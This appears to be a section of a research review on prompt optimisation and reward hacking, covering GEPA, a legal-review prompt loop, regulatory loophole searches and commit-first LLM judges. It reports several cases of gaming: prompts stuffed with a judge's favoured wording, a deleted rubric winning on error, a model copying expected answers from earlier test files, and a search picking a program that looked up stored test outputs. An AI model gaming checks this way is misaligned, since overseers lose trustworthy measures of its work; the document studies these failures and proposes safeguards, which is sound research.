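In the two settings where GEPA reached a lower reward than reinforcement learning, some strategies may have been hard to put into words. GEPA also makes a few large changes to a text, while training makes many small changes to the weights. A weaker search may help a team that deploys the prompt, since it is less likely to find exploits. But it is a problem for a team that uses GEPA to inspect a reward function before training, because training may find an exploit that the prompt search missed.

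Biddulph and Carroll closed part of the gap by showing GEPA examples of answers from a model already trained on the same reward. This helped even when they withheld that model's chain of thought, so GEPA's prompts could describe some of what the model had learned but not stated. The method requires the training run first, so it cannot serve as a low-compute check beforehand.

GEPA can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt for the GSM8K arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. Their method, which proposes explanations for the failures separately from rewriting the prompt, reached 87.6% from the same starting point. A search that can miss an improvement of more than 60 points can also miss an exploit. One reader of Biddulph and Carroll's work suggested running GEPA several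 times with different random seeds and comparing the resulting prompts. An exploit that appears in only one of five prompts would still be worth investigating.

An exploit may also be absent from the optimised prompt because the model was already using it before the search. In an early version of the word game, the instructions asked the model to judge its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism. The reward favoured this behaviour, so GEPA didn't have to add an instruction for it. Biddulph and Carroll changed the original instructions to demand as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid, which gave the search an instruction to undo. A team that finds nothing suspicious in an optimised prompt should therefore also check how the model behaved under the original one.

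### Finding loopholes in regulations

Each of these settings had one main flaw, but many of the 72 simulated rule systems in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) had several loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with other searches in these systems. They made 32 of them from real regulations by removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 were synthetic regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes into fictional worlds.

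A model read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second model translated the plan into actions from a hidden list and calculated the outcome. In one case, the goal was to fly somewhere as cheaply as possible. The trained model's plan included "hidden-city" ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. The plan also included carrying only hand luggage and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. It matched nine of the ten amendments the researchers had removed.

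The experiment compared reinforcement learning with three methods that did not change the weights and had the same number of attempts. Best-of-n generated all its plans at once. IterPrompt worked in rounds and, like the reinforcement-learning runs, added a rule against each loophole it had exploited. EvoPrompt used a language model to combine and alter a population of candidates. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

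| Method | Real regulations | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| IterPrompt | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead on the real regulations, but EvoPrompt roughly matched it on the synthetic ones, and both EvoPrompt and best-of-n beat it on the fictional ones. The averages, weighted by the number of rule systems, are 56.1% for reinforcement learning, 54.8% for EvoPrompt, 53.0% for best-of-n and 46.1% for IterPrompt. The paper also reports a 25-fold gap in score between reinforcement learning and IterPrompt. That figure compares points earned in a single simulation of social-media engagement, so it does not show that training finds 25 times as many loopholes.

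The counts make EvoPrompt look somewhat better than it was. On the real regulations, an LLM judge rated the feasibility of its plans at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning, and the researchers think EvoPrompt often invented details about the institutions. The results for planted loopholes may understate what training can do. A model trained only on the real regulations later did over 15 points better on both planted sets than models trained directly on those sets. That result comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so some of the advantage may be luck.

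Liu, Mou and colleagues think training did better on real regulations because these have many interacting loopholes, so it helps to keep adapting after the first ones are closed. Planted loopholes run out sooner. If this is right, tests with a single planted flaw may understate the advantage that training has on a complicated reward function.

None of the three alternatives was GEPA, so the results cannot show how GEPA would have done. Prompt methods also differ a great deal. *PREFPO* reports that one established method, TextGrad, gamed its evaluation criteria 86% of the time, compared with 37% for the paper's own method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against using results from one setting to rank prompt search against training, since a method may do better because it needs fewer attempts, gets better feedback or can produce a wider range of behaviour.

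The regulation experiments also suggest what can happen when a team removes an exploit and resumes the search. In five of the rule systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 and kept adding a rule against each loophole. Scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Some later plans adopted the wording of the new rules but kept the old exploit, because the rules had banned its visible form and not its underlying mechanism. Although the plans were in plain English, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes when the researchers asked it to criticise its own plans. A prompt search that resumes after each edit could likewise produce exploits that are harder for a reviewer to recognise, although Biddulph and Carroll edited their prompts only after the search had finished.

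## A production system that rewrote prompts to satisfy a language-model judge

Wahi (2026), a research engineer, ran prompt searches for several months on systems in commercial use, most of which review legal documents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes eleven ways in which the scores went wrong during this work. Unlike the flaws that Biddulph and Carroll studied, these were not planted. An LLM judge caused some of the failures, and others came from the code that turned the judge's replies into numbers or from the labels that served as correct answers.

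### The loop and its test cases

The loop, which Wahi calls PROCTOR, improves the prompt of a model that reviews contracts or other documents. It divides the work among four agents. The Critic reads the cases that the model got wrong and diagnoses the cause. The Optimizer drafts a small change to the prompt, and the Teacher approves or rejects it. These three agents cannot open files or run anything. The fourth, the Orchestrator, runs the tests and edits the prompt.

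The Orchestrator applies a change only if it passes some mechanical checks and the Teacher approves it, and then runs the training cases again. If S is the old prompt, S′ the new one and R the share of training cases passed, the change stays only if

R(S′) ≥ R(S).

R is the proxy score, and the true metric is how well the model would review documents in real use. Because the rule accepts ties, a slightly harmful change can stay in the prompt if it doesn't alter the measured result.

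Wahi used ten suites of test cases, most of them small. One has 100 cases of contract redlining (proposing edits to a contract), another has 47 cases of commercial contract analysis, and seven cover compliance with contract policies, with 9 to 19 cases each. In the tenth, a model rates 54 directories of source code from 1 to 5. A second, simpler loop uses this suite to rewrite the judge's own prompt so that its ratings come closer to reference scores.

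Human contract reviewers produced the labels for the compliance suites as part of their job. For each clause, a reviewer had recorded whether it broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. The program scores these three parts separately. Ordinary code compares the decisions and checks that the quoted words overlap by at least 0.5. A good answer can fail this check. If the reviewer marked 40 different words and the model quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 0.45. An LLM judge decides whether the model's explanation means the same as the reviewer's. In the two larger contract suites, a judge decides the whole case by checking the output against a written statement of what it should contain.

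For the code suite, senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi admits this puts a language model in the position the report warns against, but says the alternative was no benchmark.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

The judge that graded explanations sometimes failed correct reasoning because of how it was worded. In one case, the model and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The model's explanation was that a contractor does not control revenue, and the reviewer's was that such a target belongs in a different type of contract. The judge failed the model's explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

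The Optimizer then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. Some of the rise may have corrected an unfairly low starting score, since the judge had been failing good explanations. But the preamble helps bad explanations too, so the new score is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning.

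The size of the jump is uncertain. In any one compliance suite of 9 to 19 cases, a rate of 23.1% is possible only with 3 passes out of 13, and 80.0% only with 10 or 15 cases, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of cases. The judge may have scored explanations for only some cases, and for different ones before and after the change.

The acceptance rule could not stop this change, because the change raised R. New test cases would not have exposed it either if the same judge had graded them. A more useful check is to compare the judge's score with the scores for decisions and quotations, which ordinary code computes. If only the judge's score rises, the prompt may only be matching the judge's preferences.

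### Winning with a deleted rubric

The scoring code caused a stranger failure in an early prototype of the loop that tunes the judge. An optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge replied in unstructured prose. The scoring code found none of the named numeric fields it needed, so it entered a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the reference scores) fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program adopted the prompt as the best so far.

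For example, suppose five directories have reference scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4. The judge's mean error is 1.2. Giving every directory a 3 halves the error to 0.6, although a constant score contains no information about which code is better. Counting the unreadable replies would have revealed the problem at once, as would any measure of whether the scores ranked the directories correctly.

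### Deleting correct tax rules

The third failure began with the labels, which a program produced from reviewers' feedback by looking for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, the program marked the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. For example, it labelled one agreement compliant although the agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires.

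The model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the incorrect label and counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the loop removed the tax rules from the prompt, which made the model's output match the label but made the model worse at its job. Wahi gives no figure for the damage. A larger test set from the same source could have contained more labels with the same error.

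In both the rubric and the tax failures, software filled in a missing value with a plausible default and continued. Stopping with an error would have prevented both, but stopping also causes problems. In another run, a new prompt made the model return its findings as a list instead of the single object that the scoring code expected. The findings were correct, but the code crashed, and the program either halted or gave the prompt a score of zero, depending on how it handled the crash.

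### Trying to repair the judge

Wahi also tried to make the judge more accurate, using the code suite because it allows a direct comparison of numerical scores. The judge scored tidy-looking code too highly. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1 because the service kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and described the error handling as defensive.

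Over six rounds, the calibration loop produced these results on the 54 directories. The counts follow from Wahi's percentages.

| Round | Judge's prompt | Exact matches | Share | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Upper limits on scores for backend memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
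| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not improve exact agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only required the judge to write its rationale before its score. Wahi argues that the order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that gives its score first then has to justify that score, whatever the reasoning turns up. Wahi concludes that constraining the form of the output works better than advising the judge on what to value.

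The evidence for this is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five directories, and the gain over the original prompt is only three. Even if the new order corrected five scores and made none wrong, a change that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. If it also made some scores wrong, chance is a more likely explanation. The fall in mean error does support the claim, however.

Other studies disagree about the best order. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), asking for the analysis first gave better results than asking for the rating first on 85% of the metrics. *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for grading short exam answers, reports the opposite for a judge that scores each step of an answer. The overall score tended to be inflated or biased when it came after the step scores and error causes, so *SAS-Bench* puts it first. A team would have to test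 the order on its own task.

There is also evidence that rewriting a rubric can work. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned judges of online-shopping chatbots. In one of their methods, a stronger model wrote twelve new rubrics at a time, and the program tested them against the current one on recent conversations that people had scored. In one set of runs, two versions of this method had median errors 54% and 58% below those of a fixed prompt. Wahi's loop tried one change per round, so it may have searched too little.

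The improvement temporarily disappeared when Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations. The same two versions then had errors 8% and 12% higher than the fixed prompt's, but after further tuning their errors ended 32% and 25% lower. A judge tuned on recent cases may therefore need new human scores whenever the cases change. These scores were available immediately in the experiment, but a business usually can't get them that quickly.

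Wahi found a similar gap between the tuning cases and the rest. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 12 of their 15 labels (80%), but only 28 of the 54 labels overall. If the 28 include those 12, it matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. But the 15 directories are probably the ones that engineers scored. If so, a model produced all the other labels, and part of the gap may come from how that model labelled them.

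### Checks that outrank the language models

Wahi treats a judge's verdict as advice and lets fixed rules decide. Before the Teacher sees a draft, the Orchestrator rejects it if it adds more than one example or makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring). It also rejects drafts that tell the model to read files, search or run commands, break the prompt's format, or change its specified output. The Teacher can't overrule these rejections. The checks take almost no compute, but testing takes a lot. In one run on the 100-case suite, diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the change took about 15,000 tokens, and running the tests took about 45 million.

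A second safeguard is a held-out set. The Orchestrator splits a suite once, at the start, and the three other agents see only the training cases. After each round, the Orchestrator sees the overall held-out pass rate but not the individual failures, since those could guide the next change. On the 100-case suite, one search raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim of generalisation, but the held-out gain is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite often changed the result by one case. Suites with fewer than 20 cases, including all seven compliance suites, have no held-out set.

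The third safeguard began as a labelling mistake in the 47-case contract suite. One case required the model to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would give that answer, but in some early runs the model passed all 47 cases because it had copied the expected answers from files from previous tests in its working directory. Without file access, it passed 68.1%. On five other suites, it scored 100% with file access and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it.

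Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses the same idea to measure cheating in coding tasks, altering them so that no honest solution can pass. In its tests, leading models often passed anyway, and stronger models generally cheated more. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a later paper, Wahi adds that a pass doesn't prove cheating, because an ambiguous case or a bug in the scoring code can also produce one. Impossible cases should also stay out of the quality score, or the search will be rewarded for passing them.

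Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by these safeguards:

- Six were changes that the Orchestrator undid because the pass rate had dropped. In one of them it fell from 88.9% to 33.3%, which fits a drop from 8 to 3 cases in the smallest suite.
- Three drafts told the model to read files or run commands.
- Two drafts added too many examples.
- One was the deleted rubric.
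- One was a pass on an impossible case.

This makes the new checks look more effective than they were. The six reversals came after both the mechanical checks and the Teacher had approved the change, and any search that keeps only prompts with equal or better scores would have made the same reversals. The two drafts had too many examples because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three and the check allowed one. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric. That leaves the three file-reading instructions and the impossible case as clear successes for the added rules. Wahi does not report how many good changes the rules blocked.

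The safeguards also protect against some of the three failures better than others. The format check would probably catch another deleted rubric. No mechanical check would stop a short instruction to use the judge's favourite terms, and Wahi lists the judge's rigidity about wording as a problem with no deterministic solution. A change that deletes tax rules could also pass, because it is a small edit that raises agreement with the labels. The Teacher might object, but it is a language model too. The Optimizer can even end up searching for changes that satisfy the Teacher, because it gets up to three attempts at a change and retains the Teacher's objections to earlier drafts.

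### How the report compares with experiments

The report is good evidence that these failures can happen in a working business system, but it can't show how common they are. It has one author, who noticed the failures while trying to improve the systems and did not search for them methodically. All the models belong to one proprietary family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the systems are private. The report also has no controlled comparison, such as running the same search with and without the safeguards.

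Counts from other settings suggest that it is not rare for a score to rise without a real gain. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier experiments in which coding agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. In 73.8% of these optimisations, the score rose without a gain on the real task. The figures for prompts are less certain. *PREFPO* found an 86% rate of gaming for TextGrad, but this figure relies on an LLM judge that also flagged 12.8% of *PREFPO*'s starting prompts, which no optimiser had yet changed.

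An earlier laboratory experiment did compare a judge's scores with human scores. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a language model graded each essay and gave advice, and a second copy rewrote the essay. Three people then graded each version using the same criteria, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell by the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and human scores were rising again by the end.

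The judge's errors depended on the context it was given. When another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear only when the writer and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. This supports grading each version without the earlier conversation, though that would not have helped with Wahi's judge, whose preference for certain words did not depend on a shared history.

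Withholding information from a judge can also do harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its answers on advice from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to respect. The final answers were worse than the first ones on both instruction following and question answering, and on instruction following they got worse with each round.

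Prompt search against a judge can also produce real improvements in legal work. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using either a lenient or a strict judge, then had the other judge grade the answers. Scores still rose for all four models tested, by 3.5 to 12.1 points when the search had used the lenient judge and by 1.0 to 5.8 points when it had used the strict one. The strict judge's comments led to narrower prompts, some of which contained invented legal methods.

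Elganayni and colleagues also read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than the originals. They did not have lawyers grade a random sample. All ten answers were also longer, so a shared preference for length could explain part of the gain.

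## Program search scored by a judge and checked by hidden tests

Programs are easier to check than legal answers because a researcher can run tests on every candidate and withhold the results from the search. Gozel (2026) did this in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* for a small search that wrote Python functions and scored them partly with an LLM judge.

### A search that builds on its own winners

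In each round, a generator model (Claude Sonnet 5) writes eight programs for the same task. Half of a program's proxy score is the share of visible tests it passes. The other half is a grade from a judge (Claude Opus 4.8), which uses a template from the popular evaluation package DeepEval, set up as its documentation recommends. The two programs with the highest proxy scores seed the next round, and twelve rounds produce 96 programs. A second set of tests measures whether each program is correct, and its results never reach the search.

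As in other multi-round searches, each choice also changes the generator's next input. If both winners share a fault, the generator starts the next round from two highly rated examples of it, and the new programs are likely to repeat it.

Gozel counted a program as diverged if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passes all the visible tests gets 0.5 for doing so, and then needs a grade of only 0.6 from the judge to reach 0.8.

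Two of the four tasks showed no gap, because the generator wrote correct programs from the first round. On the task of parsing durations written as text, 37 of the 96 programs diverged in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the task of merging intervals, 90 programs diverged in one run and 93 in the other, and neither run recovered.

### The fault that the judge praised

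The interval task asks for a function that joins intervals if they overlap or touch. The intervals (1,2) and (2,3) share the point 2, so they become (1,3). The intervals (1,2) and (3,4) have a gap between them and should stay separate. A correct program can sort the intervals and join the next one to the last if

current_start <= last_end.

The winning program used last_end + 1 instead. It merged (1,2) and (3,4) into (1,4) because 3 is at most 2 + 1. The merged interval contains 2.5, which is in neither of the originals. The rule would be correct for ranges of whole days, since day 3 immediately follows day 2, and this may be why the mistake is easy to make.

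The visible test for touching intervals used (1,2) and (2,3), which both rules join correctly, and no other visible test distinguished the two rules. The judge gave the faulty program full marks. It wrote that the program "correctly handles touching intervals via the current_start <= last_end + 1 condition", and cited (1,2) and (3,4) as intervals the task required the program to merge. So the judge identified the faulty line and described its effect correctly, but made the same mistake about the task as the generator.

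### How much of the gap came from search

The gap already existed in the first round, before the search had selected anything. In the second interval run, only three of the 96 programs did not diverge, so at least five of the first eight diverged. Part of the gap therefore came from the generator's own errors. Gozel could have measured what selection added by having the generator write 96 programs independently, or by picking the winners at random, but the study includes neither comparison.

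A run with a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that selection did matter. The generator and the task were the same, but only 4 programs diverged and the final batch was correct. The generator could evidently write correct programs, and these filled the final batch when the judge scored them higher. Selection by the larger judge seems to have preserved a fault that better selection would have removed. With the larger judge, the share of hidden tests passed settled at two-thirds instead of continuing to fall, so the result is weak evidence that more search makes programs worse.

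*SpecBench* includes a clearer case of a search discarding a better program. Its 30 tasks are much larger, with reference solutions of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. It uses no LLM judge. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check them in combination. In one run, the search produced a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then selected a program that looked up stored outputs for the visible tests instead. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

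The worst gaps in *SpecBench* grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though the fit was weak (R² = 0.21). Gozel's four tasks are single functions, so those results may understate the problem for larger programs.

A visible test with (1,2) and (3,4) would have caught the interval fault, but someone would have had to think of it. More thorough visible tests do not always help. When *SpecBench* added tests that combined features, the gap for a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

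### Making the judge answer first

Gozel's remedy comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on arithmetic problems with the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Accuracy was low because the model had to answer without reasoning first. When it solved the same problems as a judge, it got 93% right, so it could have rejected most of the wrong answers it approved.

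Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the candidate only if the two matched. The rate fell to 1.2%, which is one accepted wrong answer in a sample of 128 questions. The judge could see the candidate answer in both versions.

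In the first version, the judge's rate of false acceptance was ten times its own error rate of 7%, which means that the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's solution. A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance cannot exceed its error rate.

The less effective version is the one commonly used. Gozel examined 24 judge templates from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that nine have the judge work through the problem with the candidate in view. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typing error. None of the 24 requires the candidate to match an answer the judge has already committed to. Some benchmarks do part of this. For example, the Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, reproduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), has the judge write its own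 answer first, but then has it choose which of two candidates is better overall.

Gozel repeated the program search with a judge that solved each task once, before any scoring, and then compared every program with that solution. The table shows how many of the 96 programs diverged and the average share of hidden tests passed in the final round.

| Task | Diverged, ordinary judge | Final correctness, ordinary judge | Diverged, commit-first judge | Final correctness, commit-first judge |
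|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 50 and 75 | 0.96 in one run, 0.67 in the other |
| Two easier tasks | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

On the intervals task, the judge committed to a correct program and the problem disappeared. On the durations task, the judge's own program was wrong because it accepted malformed text. The judge is therefore likely to mark down a correct program for behaving differently, while a program with the same fault matches its own. The ordinary judge had no fixed answer to the durations task, which may have given correct programs a better chance of winning a round.

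In the duration run that did not recover, the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's own solution, 0.67. Gozel takes this as a sign that the search settled on the judge's mistake, but calls it an observation from one run. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the task had only three hidden tests, so programs that each failed one test would score 0.67 whichever test they failed.

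The hidden tests were coarse. Gozel's rule for admitting tasks, set before the experiment, would have excluded all four. The generator solved one too easily, and the hidden tests for the other three could not measure a gap finely enough. Gozel ran all four anyway and reported the rule as a design error. For the intervals and durations tasks, one of the three hidden tests in each checked something the task description did not ask for. Removing those two tests changes none of the counts of diverged programs, but it lowers the final correctness of 0.67 to 0.50.

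Zhou had already found, in a larger experiment without a feedback loop, that having the judge commit to its own solution first can backfire. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked one per problem. When the same model was the judge, its approval rate for its picks was 58.8 percentage points higher than their pass rate on the hidden tests. Committing first widened this gap to 63.7 points because the solutions it committed to were mostly wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first narrowed the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7.

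### Checking whether the judge can do the task

If the remedy depends on the judge's own answer, a team can check in advance how often that answer is right. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, had each judge attempt each task three times and ran the hidden tests on the answers. This cost about 15 pence for the larger judge and 3 pence for the smaller one. Neither judge solved the duration task. On the intervals task, the larger judge succeeded once and the smaller one all three times, which is consistent with the smaller judge being better at selection.

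Gozel concludes that the check predicts where committing first is safe, but the interval result doesn't really support this. The judge succeeded in only one of three attempts, which should have predicted that committing first was unsafe, yet it worked in both runs. If the judge's true success rate were one in three, both runs would succeed only one time in nine. The runs may have been lucky, or three attempts may be too few to estimate the rate. A judge that solves a task half the time will still fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

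There is better evidence for the general pattern in Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, who had experts mark 1,200 model answers, most of them to questions about business and finance. They then asked language models to pick the correct answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These are the results for GPT-4o:

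| Reference given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's own answer made it a better judge when the answer was right and a worse one when it was wrong. The effect of judges' own answers was less consistent when they marked single answers instead of pairs, but expert answers helped in both cases. Krumdick and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's answers helped almost as much as experts' answers once people had confirmed that they were correct. This suggests a safeguard that takes little work for a search like Gozel's, where the judge commits to one solution per task. A programmer could review that solution, which is the standard for all 96 programs.

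However, a model that does well on a task may still judge answers to it poorly. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues compared 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation between answering well and judging well. They attribute this mainly to judges being swayed by the answers they read, which is the problem Zhou's remedy addresses.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, work out how much a judge could achieve without being swayed. Suppose a question has k possible answers, and the judge solves it correctly with probability c, spreads its mistakes evenly over the other answers, and accepts only a match. It then accepts a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is

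1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1)).

This exceeds one half only if c is greater than 1/k, so on a question with four options the judge must do better than 25%. With free-form answers, the threshold is close to zero, because two independent mistakes rarely produce the same answer.

The interval task shows why passing this threshold isn't enough. Suppose a judge solves the task one time in three and otherwise makes the same mistake as the generator. It accepts a correct program a third of the time and the faulty one two-thirds of the time, so its verdicts are less accurate than a coin toss. A useful check should therefore measure both how often the judge is right and how often it makes the same mistakes as the system it grades.

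Published benchmark scores are also a poor substitute for such a check. One judge that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested was a Claude Sonnet model. On a set of graduate science questions, it scored 84.0% excluding the questions it failed to finish, and 62.6% counting those as failures. It scored 54.7% on similar questions that were less likely to have been in its training data.

Chen, Wei and colleagues then let judges control a search over an agent's written instructions, which is close to prompt search. The judge decided whether to keep each proposed change, and the researchers measured the result against known answers. On research mathematics, the agent's final accuracy was 23.8% with a judge that had failed to tell right answers from wrong ones before the search. Accepting changes at random gave 35.0%, and using the known answers to decide gave 36.3%.

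On factual questions, a judge that had passed the advance check accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected 44% of useful ones. Final accuracy was 82.5% with this judge, 84.2% with a judge that had failed the check, 87.5% with random acceptance and 90.8% with the known answers. With only two or three runs per condition, the order of the first three could easily be due to chance. The check can help a team avoid a judge that accepts harmful changes, but passing it does not mean that the search will improve the instructions.

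## Tuning a research agent's instructions on 24 tasks

The held-out sets in the last two sections were small. Wahi's had 19 cases, and two of Gozel's tasks had only three hidden tests each. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used 500 held-out tasks, enough to measure fairly precisely how much of a prompt search's gain carries over to new examples.

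A deep-research agent looks for information and writes a report with citations. The agent tuned here used GPT-5.4 both as an orchestrator, which planned the work and assembled the report, and as a researcher, which searched a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA, which rewrites prompts based on their failures, edited both system prompts.

Each task asks a question with a known answer. The proxy score is

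reward = g · (0.25 L + 0.30 V + 0.30 S + 0.15 N).

Here g is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores 0. L is the share of citations that link to a page in the collection, V is the share whose page is relevant to the claim, and S is the share whose page supports it. N measures whether the citations are numbered properly. Language-model judges determine V and S. Code computes the rest, using a judge only when an answer nearly matches the correct one. A report with the right answer, working links, correct numbering, 90% relevant citations and 60% supported ones would score 0.85.

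Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA 24 tasks to learn from and 24 validation tasks for choosing between prompts. No news topic appeared in more than one of the learning, validation and test sets. The search produced six rewrites.

| Prompt | Rewritten from | Words in the two system prompts | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | – | 1,069 | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,754 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1 | 2,535 | 0.795 |
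| 3 | 2 | 3,068 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 2 | 3,611 | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | 4,039 | 0.805 |
| 6 | 4 | 4,336 | 0.840 |

Prompt 4 won, with a validation gain of 0.202. On the 500 test tasks, the reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The new prompt did better on 287 tasks and worse on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the test tasks. On average, the test gain was about half the validation gain.

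### How noisy a score on 24 tasks is

Suppose a prompt either passes or fails each of 24 tasks, so that each task changes the measured pass rate by 4.2 percentage points. If the prompt's true pass rate is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24), or about 9 points. The prompt will pass between 13 and 21 tasks about 95% of the time.

Suppose a search produces six prompts, all with a true pass rate of 70%. If the random errors in their scores are independent, the best score will average about 82%, so the search will seem to have gained 12 points without any real improvement. In practice, every prompt runs on the same 24 tasks, so the prompts share some of that error and the false gain is smaller. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score falls to 2 points.

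Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had this problem with a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Two rewrites of the panel's prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On 120 new examples, one rewrite scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%, compared with 53.3% for the original. These scores are also uncertain because repeated runs of the original prompts on 120 examples differed by about 3.3 points. The better rewrite also gained 5 points on a second set of 120 examples. However, it was the best of seven alternatives, and its gain on the first 120 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that.

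### Where the rest of the gain went

Memorization probably doesn't explain the research agent's validation score. Nearly half of prompt 4 was an answer key that listed questions from the learning tasks with their answers, but the learning and validation tasks had no topics in common, so the key could hardly have helped with validation. It didn't help much with the questions it contained, either. On the 24 learning tasks, prompt 4 beat the original by 0.090, about the same as on the test. The agent already found the right answer to 22 of those 24 questions without the key, which left little room for improvement.

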